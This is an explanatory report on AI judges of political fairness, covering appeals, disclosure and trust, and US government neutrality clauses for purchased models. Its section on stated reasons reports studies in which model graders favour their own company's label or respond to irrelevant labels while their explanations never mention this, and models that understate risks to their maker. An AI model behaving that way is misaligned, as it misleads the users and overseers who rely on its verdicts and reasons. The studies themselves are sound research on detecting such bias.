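The scheme is less useful when the rubric asks only for an "unbiased" answer, because the two sides may disagree about what would prove the verdict wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside disputes about the decision-maker's values. Their theory helps a student who denies using AI in an exam, but it has no procedure for one who says that schools shouldn't punish its use, because that student is contesting the rule rather than the verdict.

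They also argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to some of this evidence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. However, it covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and a blocked answer about abortion would rarely qualify.

Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, where they define contestability as giving the person affected information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to settle the case. Suppose a classifier rejects an answer to a question that begins "As a Catholic", but passes the same answer when those words are removed. That would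 be good grounds for a review if the user's religion should play no part in the decision, even if other changes would also have led the classifier to pass the answer.

Their definition is also narrower in that it covers only an individual's challenge to a past decision about them. Advice on how to get a better result next time, such as not mentioning religion in the question, is "recourse". Whether a company should use the judge at all is a question of "justification", and the company has the burden of proof. Evidence that a judge leans by ten percentage points belongs under justification, since it doesn't show that the verdict on a particular answer was wrong. Complaints about reward models belong there too, because people who lose out in training have no individual decision to contest. They can still demand that the company show its judge is reliable and fair.

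To help users find evidence, Huang and Grote would let them test a limited number of variations on the model, with a case worker to advise them. Choosing which variations to test is hard because three phrases that might have influenced a verdict can be changed in seven combinations, and ten phrases in 1,023. The limit on queries protects private information and makes it harder to copy the model, but users who know what to look for will learn more from each query. A company could combine the two theories by accepting weak evidence as a reason to review a verdict and requiring strong evidence to reverse it.

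### Do appeals make people accept a verdict?

Experiments give only weak support to the idea that a right of appeal makes people more willing to accept decisions against them. In 2020, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation decisions in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of them improved participants' ratings of the decisions' fairness, accountability and trustworthiness, or of their own sense of control. Participants used their appeals to dispute the decisions, but they also objected to the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeals form limited to whether the verdict followed the rule leaves no room for those objections.

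In the 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, where the outcome mattered more than the process, some participants wrote that they would accept an algorithm's decisions under certain conditions, such as human oversight. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study that found no evidence that human oversight made decisions seem fairer. It did find that being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, which differs from what Vaccaro and colleagues found. The setting and the design of the appeal may matter, and these results don't support a confident prediction about chatbots.

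*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can make their case. It asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated feed, using categories from German criminal law. Some had no help, some saw one category suggested by AI with a reason, and others saw AI-written arguments for and against several categories. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the balanced arguments chose the correct category more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion also didn't improve people's written reasons, and in some cases made them worse. The participants were filing reports, not appeals, but AI help with appeals could have the same problem, particularly if the assistant makes the same mistakes as the judge.

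Appeals can also cause resentment when winning one changes nothing. Appeals Centre Europe says it hears every week from frustrated users whose cases ended in a default decision. The better-supported reason to offer appeals is that they correct mistakes, but they may correct more mistakes affecting one side than the other.

### When one side appeals more

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1,000 good answers from each of two political sides. Supporters of side A appeal 20% of the rejections on their side, supporters of side B appeal 5% of those on theirs, and 80% of the appeals on each side succeed.

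| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Successful appeals | 160 | 40 |
| Errors that remain | 840 | 960 |

If each side submitted 10,000 good answers, the judge began with an error rate of 10% for both and no lean. After the appeals, the rates are 8.4% for side A and 9.6% for side B, a lean of 1.2 percentage points against side B. Every correction was right and both error rates fell, but the appeals introduced an unfairness that the judge's original verdicts didn't have. Refusing some of side A's appeals would make the rates equal again, but it would leave known mistakes in place.

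The usual statistics would hide the problem. Both sides win 80% of their appeals, which looks even-handed, but A wins 160 appeals and B wins 40, which suggests that the judge makes four times as many mistakes against A. If the company retrained the judge on its reversed verdicts, the training data would have the same imbalance, with 160 examples of unfairness to A and 40 of unfairness to B.

Real complaints can be just as uneven. Of the hate speech cases in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed the content, 1,433 were about posts a platform had left up and 77 were about posts it had removed. The centre attributes its busiest month, March 2026, to strong engagement from user groups. These groups may be bringing good cases, but people are less likely to appeal if they have no organisation behind them or expect the company to ignore them.

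Appeals still provide useful evidence of a judge's failings. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that successful appeals set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, whoever chooses to appeal. Let *F* be the number of wrong removals, *R* the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and ε the share of reversals that did not correct a real mistake, such as those made out of goodwill. Then

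*F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*

A theoretical paper by Meta employees gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the error rate was at least 4.7%. Some false reversals would lower that minimum, but the platform still missed its target unless more than about 36.2% of the reversals were wrong. The paper includes no data from an actual platform. It uses the platform's own definition of a mistake, so the calculation doesn't show whether the platform's rule is fair.

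In the example of the two sides, the reversals prove at least 160 mistakes against A and at least 40 against B, but they do not prove that the judge made fewer mistakes against B. To find out, reviewers have to check a random sample of the verdicts that nobody appealed. Suppose the judge rejected 5,000 answers from each side, and nobody appealed a correct rejection. A random sample of 500 unappealed rejections from each side would then contain about 83 mistakes against A and 96 against B. That sample is too small to measure the remaining gap reliably, but it is large enough to show that A probably does not suffer four times as many mistakes as B.

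### Who should hear the appeal, and how fast

Sending an appeal to another company's model would correct fewer mistakes than one might expect. Suppose the original judge and the second model each wrongly reject 20% of good answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models, the chance that the second model repeats a wrong rejection is

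0.2 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 65%

A second model reviewing the appeals would therefore correct only about 35% of the wrong rejections that users appealed. If the two models' errors were independent, it would correct 80%. The 35% figure could be higher or lower for political questions. The original judge would probably correct even fewer if it only reread the same answer.

A good appeal may also need more investigation than the first decision. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analyses 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform, of which 19 succeeded. The successful appeals averaged 4.9 investigative steps and the others 2.0. The sample is tiny and the disputes were commercial, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer should be able to seek out new evidence. For the abortion answer, that might mean asking a religious reader whether they recognise its case against abortion.

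Human review of appeals is more practical than human review of every verdict. The 165 million appeals in Europe average about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,400 people working eight-hour days across all the platforms. Chatbot companies could use a second model to review appeals quickly, then let users who lose again ask for a person. For political disputes, the reviewers could include people from each side, since Martel and colleagues found that Americans regard politically balanced juries as more legitimate.

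The reviewers also need some independence from the team that built the judge. For private companies, Abiri suggests a structurally separate appeals unit with its own standards, and an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator for further appeals. The company would have to keep the question, the answer, the verdict and the version of the rule used, so that the reviewers can work from the same material as the judge.

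Deadlines should depend on what the verdict affects. A voter whose question about a referendum is blocked a week before polling day can't wait 65 days, so a company might promise a verdict from a second model within seconds and one from a person within two days. A developer that disputes a published score could wait several weeks, provided the publisher marks the score as disputed in the meantime.

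An appeals system also has to handle organized complaint campaigns. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, then temporarily stop processing their complaints. A chatbot company could also treat identical complaints as one case, so that a campaign can draw attention to a verdict without delaying other appeals.

### From reversals to a new rule

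The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, the grounds for them, how long decisions take and how many they reverse, but it doesn't require them to break these figures down by political side. A useful report on an AI judge would give each side's total verdicts, appeals and reversals, along with the error rate in the random sample. The company should sort cases by the political position expressed in the disputed text, because asking users about their politics would mean collecting sensitive personal data.

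Companies may also reverse verdicts to placate whoever complains loudest. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that companies could measure this by having reviewers apply the original rule again to a sample of successful appeals, without telling them how each appeal ended. If side A's reversals fail this check far more often than side B's, the company has been giving in to pressure from A.

When reviewers repeatedly reverse verdicts for the same reason, the company should change the rule. Suppose the judge's rubric requires it to reject answers that "present religious claims as fact", and reviewers find that it also rejects answers that only report what believers think. If this mistake accounts for 60% of the 960 errors that remain against side B, rewriting the line and rerunning the judge could correct up to 576 of them. Side B's individual appeals corrected only 40. The new wording would also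 help people who never appealed, so it is a better remedy for unequal use of appeals than encouraging everyone to complain. The company could commit in advance to rewriting any line of the rubric that causes more than a set number of reversals, or to explaining publicly why it won't.

Some people will complain about a verdict that applied the rule correctly because they object to the rule itself. Reviewers who can only uphold or reverse verdicts would have to reject these complaints, however many they receive. The company could also let reviewers refer the rule to a public consultation and publish the number of complaints behind the referral. If the judge is a reward model, changing its rule will affect only future training. The chatbot has already learned from the old verdicts, so the company would also have to test whether it still has the old preference and retrain it if it does.

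## Does disclosing the judging model build trust or undermine it?

The record of reversed verdicts is only one of the things a company could disclose about an AI judge. When a classifier blocks the abortion answer, the company could tell the user any of the following:

| Part of transparency | What the user might learn |
|---|---|
| That an AI judged | No person read the answer before the system blocked it |
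| The model and company | The judge came from the same company as the chatbot |
| The rule | Answers must not recommend a position on a contested matter |
| The reasons | The last sentence favours leaving the limit to legislatures |
| The error rates by political side | The judge wrongly rejects 5% of good left-wing answers and 15% of good right-wing ones |
| The record of reversals | Reviewers reversed 30% of the verdicts that users appealed |

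These disclosures can have opposite effects on trust. In experiments, people usually trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, while an explanation of the procedure restored some trust among people who had done badly under it. Error rates would most help a user decide whether to believe a verdict, but none of the experiments described here disclosed them.

### Telling people that an AI was the judge

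In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people trust someone less when that person discloses using AI. In one experiment, similar to the case of an AI judge, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, according to a university summary of the research, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary, and even when the wording was gentler, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate.

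Trust fell after disclosure, but it fell even further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. A company whose products outsiders constantly test should expect exposure, so it risks losing more trust by keeping quiet.

The students were also judging a professor who had handed over a job they expected a person to do. Few users can expect a person to read every chatbot answer, so learning that a model checked one may disappoint them less. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants' average trust rating for a commenter was 3.69 when a label said the commenter was human, 2.93 when it said AI, and 2.83 when there was no label. A company whose judge is a model can't honestly claim that a human judged, so the relevant comparison for that company is between the AI label and no label, and the AI label did no worse.

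### Naming the model and its maker

People may object more to an AI judge they think is biased toward the other side than to AI judges in general. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of perceived bias with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, then tried to change the participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

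Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The last group read the third group's warning along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
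|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the chief executive's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The general warning made almost no difference, but the strongest message cut the share of people who gave up their view entirely from 34.4% to 22.1%. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally. Those who read the strongest message also wrote and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it.

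The gap between 23% and 28% could easily be chance, so the details about Altman may have added nothing. Still, both versions were true. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund. A campaigner could use facts like these to make the same judge look hostile to either party, so a company that names its judge can't control how people interpret the name.

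This experiment measured persuasion by a chatbot that openly argued with people. A judge that labels an answer "fair" isn't arguing for a position on housing, so readers may resist it less. But a verdict without reasons gives readers only the judge's reputation to weigh, whereas they can evaluate ChatGPT's arguments about rent control.

Fact-checking is a closer match because the chatbot judges someone else's text. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, then checked four with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one. Each chatbot searched outlets from its own side and was told to reflect that side's principles. Participants saw examples of the outlets, such as The Guardian or Fox News, but the researchers never called either chatbot liberal or conservative.

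Trust in the chatbot rose by an average of 0.93 points when it correctly called a headline true and fell by an average of 0.78 when it correctly called one false. The political distance people perceived between themselves and the chatbot affected these changes only when a true headline was itself far from their politics. For example, a conservative checking a true headline that helped Democrats gained less trust in a chatbot that seemed very liberal than in one that seemed moderate. The difference was small (a Cliff's delta of 0.27, where 0 means two sets of scores overlap completely and 1 means they don't overlap).

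In a second experiment, 293 people chose their own chatbot, and perceived distance had no significant effect. Nearly 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. With so few people using a chatbot they disagreed with, the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect.

The result from He and colleagues seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's. One explanation is that an explicit accusation of bias does more damage than a lean that people notice for themselves. The fact-checkers also cited sources and gave short verdicts instead of trying to persuade. If the accusation causes the damage, a company could name its judging model without much harm until an opponent campaigned against the model.

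Partisans can also give different weight to the same AI label. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 headlines from 0 to 10. They saw either ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, media-bias ratings from the news service Ground News, those ratings reversed, or no label. Liberals reacted most strongly when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate, while conservatives' ratings moved less.

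The partisan difference was real but small. Under the standard conversion of the paper's test statistics, ChatGPT's label accounts for about 33% of the variation that other factors leave unexplained, and differences in how political groups used the label account for less than 1%. The 33% is probably too high, since an implausible headline would tend to get both a bad label from ChatGPT and a low rating from participants. Conservatives discounted the Ground News ratings more than ChatGPT's labels, but this doesn't show that they prefer AI to institutions, because the Ground News ratings describe political lean, not accuracy.

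None of these experiments told people which model had graded another model's answer, and no direct test of that disclosure has turned up. A simple test would show people the abortion answer with the verdict "fair" and vary only the source given underneath: none, an unnamed AI judge, a judge from the chatbot's own company, or a judge from a competitor. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 400 people in each, or 1,600 across all four groups.

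### Explaining the rule

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), an early experiment on explanations, studied 103 learners in an online course who had just received a real and sometimes unwelcome grade. Classmates had marked their essays, and an algorithm had adjusted the marks for harsh and lenient graders. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and some saw the explanation along with the original marks. They then answered four questions about their understanding of the grading and its fairness, accuracy and trustworthiness. Kizilcec combined their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

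| What learners saw | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade near what they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, explanation and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners. Disappointed learners reported 0.70 points more trust with it than without it, and satisfied learners reported less, though with about 17 people per group on average, the decrease may be due to chance. Also showing the original marks reopened the gap. Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers either confused people or drew their attention back to the result they disliked. Averaged over all learners, transparency had no effect on trust.

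These learners are closer than anyone in the main studies to a user who loses a verdict. But the explanation also told them that the algorithm corrected for bias. A company could offer the same reassurance about an AI judge whether or not the correction worked.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with detail in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a laboratory study of 40 news readers. Trust was about the same with a one-line notice that AI had been used as with no disclosure. A longer notice, which described what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors, lowered both trust and willingness to subscribe. Readers also checked sources more often when they saw a disclosure, especially the long one. About two-thirds still preferred the long version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of seeing more.

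For an AI judge, this suggests a one-line notice with a link to the full rule. The study had a small sample and used news text, but the design has little downside because people who plan to appeal need the full rule and anyone who accepts the verdict can ignore the link.

### When less trust is the right result

People should trust a skewed judge less, so disclosure that lowers their trust in one has worked, even though drops in trust are scored as a harm in these experiments. It would be more useful to measure whether disclosure brings trust closer to the level the judge's record justifies.

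Without help, people aren't good at judging when to trust a chatbot. When chatbots in He and colleagues' first experiment called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose when they correctly called one true. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings made people more suspicious, although ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and was defending the view that most economists hold. The added suspicion left more people with the mistaken view.

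Error rates by political side give people a better basis for doubt. Suppose each side submits 1,000 answers, half of them bad, to the judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good left-wing answers and 15% of good right-wing ones, and that the judge catches 90% of the bad answers from each side.

| | Left-wing answers | Right-wing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers rejected | 450 | 450 |
| Good answers rejected | 25 | 75 |
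| Share of rejections that are correct | 450 / 475 ≈ 95% | 450 / 525 ≈ 86% |

A conservative who sees these figures should trust the judge's rejections of right-wing answers less, but still believe most of them. In a survey, this change would appear as a loss of trust among conservatives, and the company might conclude that publishing the figures was a mistake. A fairer test would be to show people the same kind of table for this judge and for one without a lean. The disclosure works if trust falls for the skewed judge and stays the same for the other. A general warning about bias can't produce that result, because it would be identical for both judges.

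The figures have to come from material whose faults both sides acknowledge, such as the deliberately damaged essays suggested earlier. They also need to reflect the judge and not its maker's reputation, a problem the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers addressed in their slant study by hiding the models' names from readers. A record of reversals could lower trust on the wrong side, because it mostly reflects who appeals.

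### Do the stated reasons explain the verdict?

A judging model's written reason seems to explain a particular decision, which error rates can't do. Language models produce such reasons easily, but the text may have little to do with what determined the verdict. Researchers test this by changing something irrelevant, such as the label on an answer, and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the written reason mentions the label.

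In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of answers to factual questions and pairs of short stories. They gave the two items in each pair invented labels, then swapped the labels. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950 than when the dates were swapped, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

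How often a model mentioned a label was a poor guide to how much the label influenced its choices. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although swapping that label moved its choices by only three points. On stories, labels about the author's education moved its choices by 74 points, but it mentioned them in only 13% of explanations. Across all labels and models, the average shift was about 18 points for factual questions and 23 for stories, while the average mention rate was 10% for factual questions and 2% for stories. Grading a political answer for fairness is probably more like grading a story, because there is no answer key to keep the judge focused on the content.

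The six models are now old, but newer ones do something similar. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each agent received a file of questions with four answers per question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both agents favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models. Claude Code also favoured its own company's label. On mathematical proofs, it chose the answer marked Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one marked GPT-4o 26%, where a fair grader would choose each 25%. Codex favoured OpenAI's label on everyday questions but not on proofs.

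Betley and colleagues had an AI judge check 1,000 grading sessions. It found none in which the text shown to the user mentioned the labels or a possible bias, but it didn't read the agents' private reasoning. When the researchers told the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it from both. Hiding the labels worked better than asking for fairness, which fits the earlier experiments on judges' reactions to named sources.

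Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't remove its effect either. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. Their reasoning often mentioned the conflict of interest but rarely said that it had changed the estimate. A grader might similarly note that it comes from the same company as the model it is grading, and still favour that model.

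A political lean may be even harder to find in a judge's stated reasons than a reaction to a label is. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, acknowledged the influence of hints planted in the prompt 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. The paper suggests that natural biases surface less often because they are part of what the model has learned, whereas a hint is a separate item the model can point to.

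One remedy is to make the judge record its evidence before it gives a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries, most of which had the same meaning. The judges first saw false labels saying what kind of system had written each summary, and then the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the correction, though the summaries had not changed. Asking them to reason through a list of criteria barely helped (76–82%). When they had to quote evidence for each criterion and then score using only those notes, they changed 5–22%. The paper gives no margins of error. The method also produces more ties, which are correct for equivalent summaries but might hide small differences between political essays.

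Researchers can also look for the cause of a verdict without relying on the judge's own explanation. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) links patterns in a judge's internal activity to seven kinds of bias, including reactions to prestige and social identity. Strengthening or weakening these patterns moved the scores up or down, which is much better evidence of a cause than a written explanation. Reward models usually produce scores without reasons, so *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations and filters them by testing altered answers. It identified six suspected shortcuts in one reward model using 50 pairs of answers. Training on examples built from such shortcuts made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues. Neither paper reports testing for a left or right lean.

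A user or reviewer can apply the same idea to one verdict. If the grader's stated reason for failing the abortion answer is a sentence endorsing legislatures, they can delete that sentence and run the grader again. A pass supports the stated reason, but a second failure is harder to interpret because the reason may have been true but incomplete.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how often a correct explanation fails to help an applicant, even under fixed rules. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and already owns a home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A model correctly explains that the assets are over the limit. The family reduces them and reapplies but is refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems studied, at least 95% of refusals with several separate reasons could not be reversed by fixing only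 one reason.

Across 20 models, 37% of the explanations that stated one reason in full would still have left the applicant with a refusal even after acting on them. The leading commercial models did much better than the small ones, and asking for every rule that applied helped the weaker models. An AI judge that checked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, while a strong judge that checked whether acting on them would work caught the failures. A rubric for political fairness is looser than housing law, so nobody can compute every reason for a verdict in the same way. A company could still require its judge to list every fault it found, then check the list by rerunning the judge on an answer with those faults corrected.

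### What a company may keep secret

Companies have two main reasons to withhold information about a judge. A developer who knows exactly what a grader rewards can train a model to score well without making it fairer, and people who know a classifier's exact rule and threshold can word their requests to get around it. Naming the precise version of a judge also lets people practise against a copy of it.

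These reasons don't justify secrecy about everything. Someone trying to get around a filter gains almost nothing from learning that the judge is an AI, or that it rejects more good answers from the right than from the left. Gaming a rule about political fairness is also sometimes harmless. If a developer trains a model to write equally good essays for both camps just to score well, users still get what the rule was meant to secure. Gaming does harm when the rubric measures a poor substitute for fairness, such as the number of sides an answer mentions, but publishing the rubric lets critics point that out. Anthropic evidently thought the risk acceptable, since it published its grader's prompts.

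A company can also publish most of a test and leave the rest with an auditor. Suppose it publishes 1,000 pairs of opposing requests and the auditor keeps another 350 of equal difficulty. A model passes 99% of the public pairs and 93% of the hidden ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so this six-point gap would be good evidence that the developer had trained the model to pass the public test.

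Another compromise is to publish the rule and the test but not the threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer. This makes it harder to adjust a request until it just passes. But a lenient threshold can hide a political lean, as in the earlier example of the two pass marks. An auditor therefore needs to see the threshold, even if the public doesn't, and test the judge at several others.

Delayed publication suits information that attackers can no longer use once the company replaces the judge. The company could then release the old judge's full instructions and a sample of its verdicts, with users' personal details removed, so that researchers could find faults it had missed. Delayed publication doesn't help users while the judge is still running, so the company would have to publish error rates and offer a way to appeal from the start.

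Unlike readers of published reasons, auditors with direct access to the private judge can swap the labels on an answer, remove a supposed fault, or reverse the politics of a request, then run the judge again. Opposing political groups could each nominate an auditor to reassure people on both sides, and the company could agree in advance to publish the auditors' findings, including any disagreement between them. Most users would still have to take the auditors' word, but a conservative user might reasonably trust an auditor chosen by conservatives even if they didn't trust the company.

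## What changes when a government sets the standard of neutrality?

An auditor needs a standard to check a judge against. Since July 2025 the US federal government has been setting one for the language models it buys. Under Abiri's principle of integration, rules from an elected government have a better claim to acceptance than rules a company writes for itself. But the government also takes part in the political disputes that the models describe.

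### From an executive order to contract terms

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. A vendor could apparently still sell agencies a slanted model if it disclosed the slant.

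The president's budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), dated 11 December, to tell agencies how to apply the order. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. The word "woke" appears only in the order's title, as Axios noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

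Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or system, user guides, and a way for users to complain about answers that break the principles. A general inbox is enough for complaints. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt, the types of output that filters block, any changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the methods and results of bias tests.

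Vought does not name a required test or a grader. His example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, the design Anthropic had published a month earlier. A vendor could therefore respond to the request with a score from its own model.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a way to report violations. Agency contracts should make meeting the requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

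In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued its own contract clause in a letter with the same title as the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The executive order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments intentionally, whereas this definition of neutrality also covers unintended bias. That fits the evidence better, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models can inherit preferences nobody chose. But "any viewpoint" includes false ones. A model that says the moon landing happened disfavours the view that it was faked, and the clause has no rule for when neutrality and truth conflict.

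An Energy Department contract clause requires vendors to test for bias and confirm every year that they still comply. It describes the test suites as contractor-provided, government-approved and government-defined, so it's unclear who would write them. If the department "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it can notify the vendor and set a deadline to correct the failure. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract.

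### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, revised its clause twice. The first draft, from March, was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) describe the June draft in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Will (2026) describes the final text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

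| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | "Ensure" that the model follows them | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accurate, objective answers to factual questions |
| Partisan content | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI, and no intentional partisan judgments | The same ban without the DEI example | Ban on embedding partisan judgments removed |
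| Government testing | Automated tests at any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The same | Automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Cost to the vendor of removing the model after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no stated cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

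GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which lets the agency use the new terms before formal rulemaking.

The final clause therefore kept the government's right to test and the vendor's liability after termination. It relaxed vendors' obligations but gave the government broader power to suspend a model. Vendors must now make reasonable efforts, but the government tests the model's output, so a vendor could fail a test and have its model suspended without having broken the contract.

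Vendors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias, and within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that vendors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the list of principles is gone.

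Zava (2026) recommends a model evaluation window clause to private buyers in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* because it gives them notice of a model change, access to the successor, and a chance to run their own tests. A government agency with this clause could ask both versions the same political questions before losing access to the old one, which would show whether the update had moved the model left or right.

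In March, GSA proposed that a model must not refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but the June draft dropped this term. The term would have directly affected AI judges by overriding many of the classifiers that vendors use to block answers.

The Pentagon's first plan was more ambitious. Its January 2026 AI strategy ordered officials to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes a critic, Dalton, who called the deadline unrealistic for such a hard problem. *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in May the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were asking companies to propose a testing system and government-defined benchmarks. These may not cover political neutrality.

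The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October is mostly procedural. It makes compliance with the principles mandatory and supplies three templates, one for choosing which disclosures to require, one for requesting them from vendors and one for writing them into contracts. Each part of the department can adapt their wording to its own purchases. Harper mentions no particular test or grader.

### Who can contest a finding

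Neither the budget office's memo nor the Energy Department's clause creates an appeal specifically for findings of bias, but vendors can use general contract law. If an agency terminates a contract for default, the Contract Disputes Act lets the vendor challenge the decision before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. A vendor could argue that the Energy Department broke its promise to act "reasonably."

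A suspension under the GSA clause is harder to fight because the government can impose one at any time without first finding a violation. The vendor may also lack evidence. In March, GSA proposed keeping its benchmarks and methods secret. The June draft required GSA to reveal them if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against a vendor, but Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention this requirement, so vendors can't assume it survived.

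Keeping the questions secret stops vendors from training their models to pass the test. But the automated tests will need some kind of judge to score political answers, and if the government keeps the judge secret too, no outsider can measure its errors.

Users have fewer rights than vendors. Federal staff can report a biased answer, and the Energy Department's vendors must have a process for handling reports. But neither the department nor the budget office promises a ruling or a reply to the person who complained. The EU's Digital Services Act requires both when users complain about decisions on their own posts.

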